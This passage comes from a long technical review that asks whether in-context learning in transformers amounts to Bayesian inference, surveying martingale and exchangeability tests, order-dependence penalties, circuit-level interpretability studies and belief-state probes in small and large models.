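De Finetti's theorem, named after the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, supplies the converse. If a predictor's probabilities are exchangeable for sequences of every length, then, under mild conditions, some prior π over urn-like sources θ satisfies

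p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁ | θ) ⋯ p(xₙ | θ) π(θ) dθ.

A predictor that ignores order in this sense forecasts exactly as if someone had picked a source from π and drawn from it repeatedly. The theorem lets us test whether such a prior exists by checking the predictor's outputs, without finding the prior.

The betting observer fails the condition. The observer gives red, red, blue a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08, but gives red, blue, red a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, because red and blue are tied after two draws. No prior over urns can reproduce all of this observer's bets. The defender's 5/8 and 3/8 worked only because the critic had looked at a single sequence.

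Shuffling the earlier draws never changes this observer's next forecast, which depends only on which colour has been drawn most often. So a model's predictions can be unaffected by the order of its prompt even if the model is not exchangeable. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) criticises earlier work for overlooking this distinction and identifies the martingale property as a further requirement for exchangeability.

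The martingale property concerns a model's forecasts of its own later forecasts. Write fₙ for the forecast after n items. If the model generates the next k items itself, then on average its forecast should end up where it started:

E[fₙ₊ₖ | first n items] = fₙ.

After one red ball, the Bayesian predictor gives red a probability of 0.68. This forecast rises to 0.765 if the next ball is red and falls to 0.5 if it is blue. The average is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68, which equals the current forecast, so there is no drift. The betting observer gives red 0.8 after one red ball, then stays at 0.8 if the next ball is red and falls to 0.5 if it is blue. The average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74, so a drop in its confidence is predictable before the next ball is drawn.

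Every exchangeable predictor has the martingale property, so a model that lacks it cannot be Bayesian in the urn-like sense. Having the property is weaker evidence that a model is Bayesian. For example, a program that starts with a few answers and repeatedly adds a copy of a randomly chosen earlier one has the property, because its forecasts do not drift on average.

### Language models and their own continuations

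*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied the martingale test to Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test used three kinds of artificial data, which were coin flips with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 probability of heads, numbers from a bell curve with variance 1, and written descriptions of patients. Half the patients had a symptom, and the disease was present in 70% of those with the symptom and 30% of those without.

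Falck and colleagues gave each model a set of observations, 50 in the main coin experiment, and had it generate many continuations. They checked whether the average of the generated items changed between the start and end of a continuation. A second statistic measured whether such changes were correlated with the items before them, which the martingale property also rules out. They compared both statistics with the range that an exact Bayesian predictor produces under the same sampling procedure.

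That comparison requires a prior, but with this much data the choice of prior hardly matters. In one setting, replacing a uniform prior on the coin's bias with one that expects about one success in twelve moved the limits of the range by around 0.0001. A model outside the range is therefore unlikely to match any reasonable prior, which answers most of the free-prior objection for data of this kind.

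On coin flips, most models stayed within the range over continuations of 25 items, with GPT-4 the main exception. Models left the range more often over 100 items. On the bell-curve data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly left the range, and GPT-3.5 did so in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models tested on the patient descriptions, failed there too. Both also did worse on coin flips than the larger GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suggest that the cause may be instruction tuning, the extra training that makes models follow requests.

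They also measured how quickly uncertainty about the coin's bias shrank as observations increased. They estimated the bias from each continuation and used the spread of these estimates to measure uncertainty. Uncertainty shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 than for a Bayesian predictor, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few observations. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian predictor.

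Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Their conclusion holds for exact, exchangeable prediction by the models and data they tested. One reason not to extend it further is that small errors accumulate over a continuation, as they point out. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. This could explain why the coin results were worse for long continuations. To limit this effect, they restricted the length and removed outliers, and the bell-curve failures appeared within 50 items.

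The other reason is that drift is compatible with Bayes' rule if the source may change. A Bayesian observer who suspects that someone occasionally swaps the urns will give a distant ball a probability closer to 0.5 than the next ball. Number sequences in ordinary text often depend on order, so a model trained on text might well allow for a changing source. A failed martingale test therefore shows only that the model does not combine Bayesian prediction with the assumption of a fixed source. If the experimenter knows that order is irrelevant, the drift is a mistake whether the model departs from Bayes' rule or allows for a changing source. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that uses a language model to fill in the missing half of a clinical trial. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) gives a similar warning about simulated data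 in social science.

The models in the experiment date from 2023 or earlier, so the result is a finding about that generation.

### What the violations cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction on exchangeable data, and ask how much they increase log loss. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 0.68, and a model gives 0.74 for one ordering of the examples and 0.62 for another. The average of the two forecasts equals the Bayesian forecast, but using either one alone adds about 0.012 bits of log loss per forecast. Chlon and colleagues prove that the model's total loss relative to the Bayesian predictor is always the sum of the averaged forecast's loss and a penalty for using a single order.

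Chlon and colleagues measured the loss in two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from 2024. After 256 random digits, the models' forecasts lost 0.020 bits (7B) and 0.011 bits (14B) more than the Bayesian ones with two possible digits, and 0.039 and 0.022 bits more with four. Before calculating these figures, they mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into the models' own to avoid probabilities near zero.

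After 256 digits, though, copying the observed frequencies gives almost the same forecasts as Bayes' rule, as Chlon and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison is more informative with few examples. After four binary digits, the 7B model's forecasts, averaged over orderings, were 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequencies. Adding one to every count, as the generalizing predictor for balls and urns does, removed nearly all of that difference. The experiment therefore supports smoothed forecasts over raw frequencies but cannot identify a single prior.

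The penalty for depending on order also varies between models. When the models answered questions from several pieces of evidence, averaging over orderings reduced prediction loss by about 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.014 bits for Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the order dependence seems to come from the way transformers encode position. Restarting the position numbers at each example reduced the variation in Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts by a factor of about 21, but made them slightly less accurate. Small transformers that Chlon and colleagues trained without position information, and with a readout that ignores order, showed no variation beyond rounding error.

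*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) treats dependence on position as a clear violation of exchangeability. Its method permutes the context and filters out non-Bayesian generations to keep its Bayesian assumptions.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B the same commonsense question repeatedly, keeping its earlier answers in its context, and recorded the exact probability it gave each option. The average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the context with five answers sampled separately from the model removed most of the early drift.

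Kim and colleagues describe the settled model as a coherent predictor, but they note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property and does not prove it. I think the result is even weaker evidence of inference, because the repeated answers contain no new information about the question and the answer-copying program would settle too. Kim and colleagues tentatively suggest that the accumulating answers act as a summary of the model's uncertainty, which then feeds back into its next forecast.

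### Renaming the symbols

Under Bayes' rule, posterior probabilities also stay the same if every symbol in a problem is renamed and the hypotheses are renamed to match. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) uses this invariance to build a test in which the prior is known exactly.

Their main task has 16 symbols and two classes of rules. A shift adds a fixed number to its input and wraps around at 16, so there are 16 shifts. The other class contains every one-to-one rule, about 20 trillion of them. For each training sequence, they choose a class by a fair coin toss, pick a rule from it at random, and show pairs of inputs and outputs. Any first pair fits one shift. If the second pair fits the same shift, it was certain under the shift class but had a 1 in 15 chance under the larger class, so the probability of the shift class rises from 0.5 to 0.94. After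 a third matching pair, it is 0.995.

Dalal and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.8 million parameters on this mixture and compared the entropy of its forecasts with the Bayesian value. When the symbols were the integers 0 to 15, the average error was 0.12 bits. In another version, they renamed the symbols at random in every sequence and supplied a header giving their order. The model still had the information needed to recognise a shift, but the error rose to 1.28 bits.

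Increasing the network's size from 2.8 million to 316 million parameters reduced the error with renamed symbols only from 1.28 to 1.17 bits, whereas the error with integers had already dropped to 0.005 bits at 152 million. The network could learn arithmetic on arbitrary symbols as long as each symbol always meant the same thing. When Dalal and colleagues scrambled the names once and kept them the same in every sequence, the error was just 0.009 bits.

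The type of rule also mattered. Some rules swap symbols in pairs, so that if *a* goes to *b*, then *b* goes to *a*. Recognising such a rule requires no arithmetic, and renaming the symbols did not hurt performance on these rules.

| Structured rules | Alternative | Error with integers (bits) | Error with new names each time (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | Any one-to-one rule | 0.12 | 1.28 |
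| Multiplication by a fixed number | Any one-to-one rule | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Swaps in pairs | Any one-to-one rule | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Swaps in pairs | Cycles of three symbols | 0.077 | 0.076 |

Dalal and colleagues trained separate networks on parts of the problem to find out where the renamed network went wrong. One learned to translate the new names back into integers with 100% accuracy. Another, which had to translate and then add, reached only 18.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In the original network, removing the header or replacing it with a wrong one made no difference, so the network was not using it.

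A defender of the Bayesian account could choose another prior here too. The renamed network did learn that a one-to-one rule never repeats an output, so it behaves much like a Bayesian predictor whose prior excludes shifts. But shifts produced half of its training sequences. A prior that includes shifts when names are stable and omits them when names change describes the limits of what the network learned to compute, not its training data. The claim that the network is Bayesian for its training distribution therefore fails, and the log-loss theorem allows for such a failure.

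Dalal and colleagues also gave the pair-swapping task to five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' uncertainty fell as evidence accumulated, and their implied class probabilities moved in the right direction. But their entropy errors were between 0.55 and 1.07 bits, far above the small network's 0.011. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest entropy error, yet its implied class probabilities were off by 0.50 on average, which means it did not reliably choose between the classes.

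These figures indicate a direction at most. The small network had been trained on this exact mixture, while it was new to the commercial models, and Dalal and colleagues had to estimate those models' forecasts from the five most probable tokens or from 20 samples. The prompts also used integers, so this part of the study did not test renaming and leaves open whether a large language model would fail as the small network did.

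### Which claims can fail

The claim that a model is Bayesian can be tested if it restricts the sources, or if it specifies a reference predictor and a margin of error.

| Claim | What would count against it | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|
| Some prior over some sources reproduces the outputs | Nothing | True of any model |
| The model forecasts as if from a fixed but unknown source | Drift, or probabilities that depend on order | Falck and colleagues found drift in models from 2023 and earlier |
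| The model loses little compared with a stated Bayesian predictor | Extra log loss above a margin set in advance | Chlon and colleagues found small losses on random digits |
| The model is optimal for its training distribution | A Bayesian predictor with lower loss on the same data | False for Raventós and colleagues' high-diversity networks and for Dalal and colleagues' renamed shifts |

For a large language model, the last claim cannot be tested in practice, because the test requires the prior over everything in the training text. Researchers can check for drift, order effects and sensitivity to names without that prior if they construct the data so that order and names are irrelevant. These tests can show that a model departs from Bayesian prediction on those data. If a model passed all of them, its forecasts would be consistent with some prior over fixed sources, but the tests would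 not identify that prior or show that it also governs the model's response to ordinary text.

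## Do matching predictions show which computation a model performs?

A model that passes every test of its forecasts could still be computing them by many different methods. The two-urn game is small enough to write out some of these methods in full.

### Three programs for the urn game

One program, the updater, carries out the Bayesian calculation directly. It stores a probability for each urn, revises both by Bayes' rule after every ball, and averages the two urns' proportions of red, weighted by those probabilities.

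Another program, the counter, stores a single number d, the reds so far minus the blues. It adds one for each red, subtracts one for each blue, and gives red a probability of

0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + 4^(−d)).

The last program, the table, does no arithmetic. It stores the correct forecast for each of the 2,047 possible sequences of up to ten draws, and it returns the forecast for the sequence it receives.

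The updater, the counter and the table all forecast 0.68 after the draws red, red, blue. Their forecasts also match on every other sequence of up to ten draws, so testing only those sequences cannot show which program is running.

Longer sequences can distinguish these computations. The table has no entry for eleven draws. The updater and the counter would always agree if arithmetic were exact, but computers round. Suppose the updater keeps six decimal places. After eleven reds in a row, urn B's probability rounds to zero and stays there, because each update multiplies it by another number. If eleven blues follow, the counter forecasts 0.5 again, while the updater still forecasts 0.8.

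Damage to the stored numbers also separates the programs, even on short sequences.

| Program | Change made after red, red, blue | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Updater | Set urn B's probability to zero | It forecasts 0.8 from then on, whatever it sees |
| Counter | Add one to d | It forecasts as if it had seen one more red ball |
| Table | Overwrite the entry for red, red, blue | That forecast is wrong and all the others are still right |

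The counter is defined without reference to urns, but there is a good argument that it implements Bayes' rule and so does the same thing as the updater in different units. The odds on urn A are 4^d, so d is the base-4 logarithm of the odds, and adding one to d is equivalent to multiplying the odds by four. The expression 1/(1 + 4^(−d)) is the posterior for A.

The counter seems to update a posterior, even though d is only a tally and whoever wrote the program need not have heard of priors or likelihoods. Its later forecasts depend on d in the way that a Bayesian's depend on the posterior. Its prior is also easy to change, since starting d at 1 instead of 0 amounts to a prior of 0.8 on urn A. The table does not seem to update a posterior, because its entry for red, red, blue has no influence on its entry for the next sequence, and a new prior would mean rewriting nearly every entry. This distinction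 depends on what happens inside the programs, since their forecasts are identical.

### One forecast, two posteriors

The three programs all agree with a single posterior, but matching forecasts can fail to identify that posterior. Suppose a rival observer considers three possible urns instead of two: one all red (prior probability 0.18), one all blue (0.18), and one with equal numbers of each colour (0.64). This observer forecasts red with probability 0.5 before any draws, 0.68 after one red, and 0.765 after two reds. The original two-urn observer makes the same forecasts after every sequence of up to two draws.

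After two reds, the two-urn observer is 94% sure that the urn is 80% red, while the three-urn observer thinks there is a 53% chance that it is all red and a 47% chance that it is evenly mixed. Their forecasts don't differ until the third ball is drawn. If it is blue, the urn can't be all red, so the three-urn observer puts the chance of red on the next draw at 50%, while the two-urn observer puts it at 68%.

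*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) starts from this problem. Its example is a regression with two weights, in which a Bayesian predictor has seen one input, (1, 1), with the target 1, so the weights add up to about 1. A Gaussian prior favours an even split. A spike-and-slab prior, under which some weights are likely to be zero and others large, favours giving nearly all of the total to one weight, with either weight equally likely to receive it. Both posteriors have the same mean, (0.5, 0.5). For the input (1, −1), the target is the difference between the weights, and the forecast distribution has one peak under the Gaussian prior and two under the spike-and-slab prior. Both distributions have a mean of zero, so an experimenter who compares point predictions, as Raventós and colleagues did, would see no difference.

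Comparing whole probability distributions helps, but Aswadi and colleagues point out that it does not remove the ambiguity. When the next item is one of a few symbols, the forecast depends only on the posterior mean, as with the urns. The ambiguity shrinks as the contexts get longer. If the order of items doesn't affect a sequence's probability, the forecasts for all sequences of every length would determine the prior, by the uniqueness part of de Finetti's theorem. The full set of outputs therefore contains more information about the implied prior than researchers usually get by comparing next-item forecasts.

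### Recovering a posterior from continuations

Aswadi and colleagues use predictive Monte Carlo, a method from Bayesian statistics. The model continues a prompt many times, the experimenter estimates the latent task from each completed sequence, and the spread of the estimates is the model's implied posterior. Starting from an empty prompt gives its implied prior. Falck and colleagues measured uncertainty about a coin's bias in a similar way.

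The method would distinguish the two observers who make the same prediction after two reds. If the two-urn observer generates a thousand more balls, about 94% of the possible continuations are close to 80% red, and the rest are close to 20% red. For the three-urn observer, 53% of the continuations are all red, and the rest are about half red.

As a first check, Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on coin flips, with every bias of the coin equally likely. Its continuations from an empty prompt closely matched that uniform prior, and its continuations from 32 flips with five ones closely matched the exact posterior. They then studied balls and urns, linear regression and Markov chains. For regression they had to change the network's output, because earlier networks produced only an average, which can't be sampled to generate a continuation.

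In networks trained on four or eight tasks, the recovered prior matched the training tasks, and the posterior after a familiar kind of prompt matched the memorizing predictor's. The recovered posteriors also showed transient generalization and the shift towards the generalizing predictor at high task diversity. In the balls-and-urns task, this shift was visible in the posteriors but not in a comparison of forecasts after 16 draws.

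The method assumes that the model's own continuations behave, at least in the long run, like draws from a fixed source. For Markov chains, it assumes that the transition probabilities stay fixed and every state keeps recurring. Aswadi and colleagues did not verify these assumptions for their networks, and they say that no practical test exists. They argue that if a recovered distribution matches a known reference, the match is enough to validate it. That is reasonable, but it only helps when the experimenter already knows the answer. On regression prompts unlike the training data, the recovered posterior matched neither reference predictor. The network may have had some third posterior, or its continuations may have broken the assumptions, in which case the samples are not draws from a posterior. Aswadi and colleagues do not know which explanation is correct. The drift that Falck and colleagues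 found in language models is a reason for caution about larger systems, and it is still unknown whether the method transfers to them.

Even where it works, predictive Monte Carlo uses only a model's outputs. Aswadi and colleagues describe the recovered distributions as what a network has "internalized", and take agreement on both prior and posterior to indicate that the network encodes the prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. But the method returns the same prior and posterior for the updater and the counter, because they generate the same continuations apart from rounding, even though only the updater stores a probability for each urn. The method would detect the ten-draw table, which cannot produce a long continuation, but it would not detect a big enough table.

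### Four predictors and four circuits

Finding out which computation a network performs requires interfering with its parts. Gibson, Cui and Reddy did this in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), using networks whose forecasts they had also compared with Bayesian predictors.

Each latent task is a Markov chain, defined by a table of transition probabilities between ten states. The training sequences, each up to 256 states long, came from K randomly drawn chains, with K between 8 and 1,024 in the main runs. The transformer trained on them had two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, and a 64-dimensional residual stream.

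They compared the forecasts with four Bayesian predictors, two memorizing and two generalizing. One of each kind looks only at how often each state occurs, and the other looks at transitions, meaning pairs of neighbouring states. The generalizing predictor based on transitions, for example, gives state b after state a a probability of

(times b followed a + 1) / (times anything followed a + 10).

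One of the two transition-based predictors is optimal for the K training chains, and the other is optimal for new chains. The frequency-based predictors discard information about order.

Every network first resembled the frequency-based generalizing predictor. With few chains, it moved to frequency-based memorizing and then gradually to transition-based memorizing. With many chains, it jumped abruptly to transition-based generalizing. With an intermediate number, it generalized for a while and then gradually shifted to memorizing. Networks needed at least about 94 chains to reach transition-based generalization at all.

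Gibson and colleagues then looked for a circuit behind each type of behaviour. The network has 23 connections, each carrying one part's output to a later part. They ran the network on 512 sequences and recorded the signal on each connection. Then they removed one connection at a time, by replacing its signal with the average over the sequences, and measured how much the forecasts changed. They kept the connections that mattered most and removed all the others together, to check that the remaining circuit still produced similar forecasts. After minor corrections to three of the four circuits, all four did. Removing any further connection made the match worse, and adding one back did not help much.

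| Behaviour | Circuit |
|---|---|
| Generalizing from frequencies | The first attention head averages over the whole sequence, and the first MLP turns the average into a forecast |
| Memorizing from frequencies | The first head averages in the same way, and both MLPs combine the result with the current state to retrieve a stored chain |
| Generalizing from transitions | The first head links each state to the one before it, and the second head finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next |
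| Memorizing from transitions | The first head links neighbouring states, the first MLP encodes each pair, the second head averages the codes over the sequence, and the second MLP retrieves a forecast |

The circuit for generalizing from transitions is an induction head, which researchers had already found in large language models. It works like searching a text for the last few uses of a word to see what followed each one.

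Gibson and colleagues call the circuit for memorizing from transitions a task recognition head. In symbols, with sᵢ for the state at position i,

φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) and forecast = ψ(sₙ, φ).

The first MLP computes a function λ that encodes each pair of states, and the average code, φ, is called the task vector. The second MLP computes ψ, which combines the task vector with the current state. The code has to be non-linear. If it were a sum of one vector for each state, averaging would keep only how often each state occurs and lose which states were paired.

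Researchers tested this reading by running the network on a sequence from one chain and replacing its task vector with one from a different chain's sequence. The network kept the current state but predicted with the other chain's probabilities. This is much stronger evidence about the computation than matching predictions, because the swap would not have changed the predictions of a network that didn't use the task vector.

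So in these networks, behaviour was a good guide to mechanism. Attention patterns, measured across the whole range of training times and numbers of chains, grouped the networks the same way the forecasts did. There is less evidence for the detailed circuits, which Gibson and colleagues traced in representative networks trained on 32 chains for memorizing and 1,024 for generalizing. The transition-based memorizing circuit did not reproduce the forecasts of networks trained on 64 and 128 chains well, and a good match needed many more connections. Swapping task vectors still worked in these networks. They apparently use the same general scheme with more complicated circuits, although the same Bayesian predictor describes their behaviour.

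The circuits also explain results that the reference predictors do not. Near the boundary at 94 chains, Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Some quickly formed an induction head, while others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. They attribute this difference to a race in which the circuit that becomes useful first receives more of the training signal and holds the other back. Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled the number of chains at the boundary, and speeding up memorization by feeding the chain's identity directly to the second MLP raised that number about tenfold.

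The slowdown poses a difficulty for a purely behavioural account. It changed neither the data nor the architecture, so it left unchanged the two predictors' losses and complexities, on which Wurgaft and colleagues' formula depends. The formula could match the new boundary only with refitted constants.

Gibson and colleagues also estimate that their network would never switch to memorizing above roughly 7,000 chains, because the second MLP could not decode that many task vectors. This would support Raventós and colleagues in the dispute over whether every network eventually memorizes. But the figure is an extrapolation, and Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that such a limit is hard to observe when the loss falls slowly.

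### A second way to generalize

A network's forecasts can match the transition-based generalizing predictor even if the network has no induction head. In the same paper, Gibson and colleagues show this with a minimal model that contains only the essentials of the task recognition head. One MLP encodes each pair of neighbouring states, the model averages the codes, and another MLP turns the average and the current state into a forecast. The model has no attention heads, so it cannot form an induction head.

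The model memorized the chains when it was trained on few of them, as expected. When trained on very many, it came close to the optimal generalizing predictor, provided that the task vector could hold about 100 numbers, the number of transition probabilities in a ten-state chain. The task vector then carries the sequence's transition statistics, and the second MLP reads off the ones for the current state. Similarly, when Gibson and colleagues forced a full transformer's second attention head to average over all positions, which rules out an induction head, the usual four types of behaviour still appeared once the residual stream was about 100 numbers wide.

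Two different circuits can thus produce the same near-optimal forecasts, and the same circuit design can memorize or generalize depending on its training. The unrestricted networks learned the induction head, possibly because their residual stream held 64 numbers, too few for the alternative, but nobody could have inferred that from the forecasts. Someone who has traced circuits in a family of networks can reasonably guess another member's circuit from its behaviour. That guess relies on the earlier tracing and may not hold if the width or architecture changes.

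### Forcing a network to infer the task

An earlier experiment instead built the inference into the model. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard transformer with one that had a bottleneck. When the standard version processes a new query, it can attend to every example in the prompt, so it could predict by copying the targets of the most similar examples without working out the task. In the bottleneck version, one network compresses the examples into a short vector, and another predicts from only that vector and the query.

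Mittal and colleagues expected the bottleneck to help on unfamiliar inputs, because a predictor that has inferred the weights of a linear regression can apply them to any input, while one that copies from similar examples needs inputs close to those examples. They tested transformers with and without the bottleneck on regression, classification, visual puzzles from intelligence tests, a game about combining potions and stones, and data on switched-off genes. On familiar inputs the two designs did about equally well, with a slight edge for the standard transformer. For regression and classification, the unfamiliar queries were spread three times as widely as those in training. Both designs did badly on them in regression, the bottleneck slightly worse, and did well in classification. The two designs also did about equally well on new combinations of familiar elements in the puzzles, the game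 and the gene data.

On most tasks with a known latent variable, the bottleneck had captured that variable. A linear readout could recover it from the vector, and extra training to make the vector encode it brought almost no improvement. The problem was in the network that had to use the vector. When Mittal and colleagues replaced that network with the correct formula, such as multiplying the query by the inferred weights, performance on unfamiliar inputs improved greatly on most tasks. Non-linear regression was an exception, probably because its latent variable, the full set of weights of another neural network, was too hard to infer.

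Bayesian prediction has two stages, inferring the task and forecasting from it. These networks learned the first much better than the second, so a network can have an accurate internal estimate of the task and still forecast poorly. Good forecasts on familiar data also do not show that a network has such an estimate in a usable form. Mittal and colleagues searched the bottleneck design and the standard transformer for internal units that they could alter to make the network predict as if the task were different, and found them only in the bottleneck design.

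That failure is weaker evidence than the success, because a task estimate spread over many layers and positions would be easy to miss. Gibson and colleagues did find a task vector in an ordinary transformer and could swap it, though on a different kind of task. The comparison also uses average error, and two networks with the same average error can make different individual predictions.

### When two networks count as doing the same thing

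Models with different internals can perform the same computation, as the comparison of the updater and the counter suggests. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three one-layer transformers from different random starting weights on a single Markov chain with four states. All three predicted nearly optimally, but their trained weights had almost nothing in common. Schiffman searched each model's 64-number internal state for the smallest set of directions that its predictions depended on, and found three directions in each. Removing those directions reduced a model's accuracy to chance, and keeping only those directions preserved its accuracy.

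The three directions differed between networks. But a linear map from one network's directions to another's made them match, with correlations near 0.99. An update rule fitted to each network also reproduced the dynamics of the true chain. Schiffman concludes that researchers should study what such networks share instead of the wiring of any one of them.

This is evidence that matching predictions can reveal something about a model's internal computation, but the task made agreement likely. Distinguishing four states takes only three independent directions, which left little room for alternatives. The task also used one fixed chain, so there was no latent task to infer from the context. On a richer problem, addition on a 53-hour clock, three networks all learned to add by rotation but used different sets of rotations.

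Whether two networks perform the same computation therefore depends on which differences we ignore. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports one algorithm in three language models while allowing the attention heads, the layers and the strength of the effects to differ. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats sameness as something we can study without first interpreting either model. If we allowed one program's stored numbers to be translated into another's, the updater and the counter would count as the same computation. The table would still count as a different one, because its entries do not affect one another.

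## What has been found inside models that behave like Bayesian predictors?

Different circuits can produce the same forecasts, so the only way to find out how a network makes them is to look inside. Researchers usually start with a probe, a simple formula (often a linear regression) fitted to read some quantity off the activations. Suppose the table program from the urn game also wrote the posterior to a log file that it never read again. A probe would read the log perfectly, but editing the log would not change any forecast. A successful probe therefore shows only a correlation. To show that a network uses a posterior, researchers have to change it and check that the forecasts move as Bayes' rule requires. Gibson and colleagues came close to this when they swapped task vectors between Markov-chain sequences, but most of the other evidence is weaker.

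### Belief states in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, began this line of work. They trained small transformers on hidden Markov models with three to five states. The transition probabilities stayed the same in every sequence, so a network could store them in its weights and had to infer only the current hidden state from the context. An ideal observer does this with a belief state η, a list of probabilities for the hidden states, and revises it after each symbol x:

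η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

Each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one given state to another. The formula is Bayes' rule, adjusted for the hidden state's movement.

A belief state can contain more than the next forecast. One of the paper's examples is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0, 1 knows that the random digit comes next. After 1, 0, the next digit is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. Both cases give a 0.5 chance of a 1, but the belief states differ, and so will later forecasts. A probe can therefore distinguish beliefs from forecasts here, which is impossible in the two-urn game.

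In the main experiment, the possible beliefs about three hidden states form a fractal. A linear regression found a plane in the 64-number residual stream where the activations reproduced that fractal. The result held when Shai and colleagues fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, and the pattern vanished when they shuffled the pairing of beliefs and inputs. A second process, which emits two random bits and then a bit that depends on both, has 36 belief states, many with identical forecasts. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than distances between forecasts (0.31). For this process, the regression failed on each layer alone and worked only on the activations of all layers together.

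This is good evidence that the networks keep the distinctions an ideal observer needs, but it is only correlational. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the networks use these representations for Bayesian updating, and they do not know whether a circuit for it exists.

### Networks that match a known posterior

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal and colleagues make the stronger claim that they have found the mechanism. They trained transformers with about 2.7 million parameters on tasks where the posterior has an exact formula and there are too many hypotheses to memorize. In one task, each sequence uses a new one-to-one mapping on 20 symbols, and the Bayesian prediction for a new input gives equal probability to every output that has not yet appeared. In another, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols,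 and a header gives the network that model's probabilities.

The forecasts were very close to the Bayesian ones. The average error in entropy was 0.003 bits on one-to-one rules and 0.000075 bits on hidden Markov models for sequences of 20 symbols, the training length. The mean total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two forecasts give to the same event, was 0.027 for new inputs under one-to-one rules and 0.018 for hidden Markov models.

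These figures are not quite consistent. The reported KL divergence for hidden Markov models is 0.00011 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and a mean divergence that small would limit the mean total variation distance to about 0.007. At least one of the two figures must be wrong, unless they come from different data. A second transformer of almost the same size, which the team trained to compare architectures, had an entropy error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times that of the first. The match is close by any of these figures, but "exact", the paper's word, is too strong.

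On longer sequences the error grew smoothly, to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 at 50. Agarwal and colleagues call this strong evidence of a recursive algorithm that updates its belief after each symbol. But attention passes information from earlier positions to later ones only once per layer, so this nine-layer network cannot pass a belief through 50 positions one after another. It must combine evidence from many symbols at once, and the paper's analysis of the network's parts does not show how it does this.

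They also renumbered the hidden states, and the error stayed the same. But their sampling method makes a renumbered process exactly as likely as the original, so any network that does well on new processes would pass this test.

In the proposed three-stage mechanism, the first layer gives each hypothesis a separate direction, the middle layers suppress the hypotheses that the examples rule out, and the last layers encode the remaining uncertainty more precisely. The evidence for this mechanism is of different kinds.

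| Finding | Grade | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing any one layer raised the entropy error more than tenfold | Intervention | What each layer computes |
| Removing one first-layer head did far more damage than removing any other head | Intervention | Whether that head sets up hypotheses |
| Key vectors, which attention uses to match positions, overlap little in the first layer | Correlation | Whether the forecasts depend on the small overlap |
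| In later layers, attention concentrates on inputs that are still relevant | Correlation | Whether this is how the network rules hypotheses out |
| A probe for the posterior's entropy improves most across the MLP layers | Correlation | Whether later parts use what the probe reads |
| Attention outputs lie along a curve ordered by entropy | Correlation | Whether the curve encodes uncertainty or something that varies with it |
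| A network trained without attention in its top two layers fails on long sequences | Comparison of two networks | What late attention does in the original network |

The removals show that the network depends on these parts. The tenfold increase in error is small in absolute terms, from 0.003 bits to about 0.03, in a task where the entropy starts above 4 bits. Removing a layer also gives the later layers inputs unlike any they had in training, which would harm almost any network, regardless of what it was computing.

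The curve is the main geometric evidence, but there is a simpler explanation for it, which is that the network could be encoding position without encoding uncertainty. Under one-to-one rules with no repeated inputs, the entropy depends only on how many pairs have come before, so a curve ordered by entropy is also ordered by position.

The evidence from key vectors is weaker still. Agarwal and colleagues measure overlap by the average absolute cosine, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for parallel ones. They report 0.052 for the network trained on one-to-one rules, against 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), a follow-up on language models, gives the formula √(2/πd) for random vectors in d dimensions. With d = 192, that comes to 0.058, so most of the difference disappears. For the hidden Markov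 network, which has 256 dimensions, the measured overlap was 0.061, higher than the 0.050 the formula gives for random vectors.

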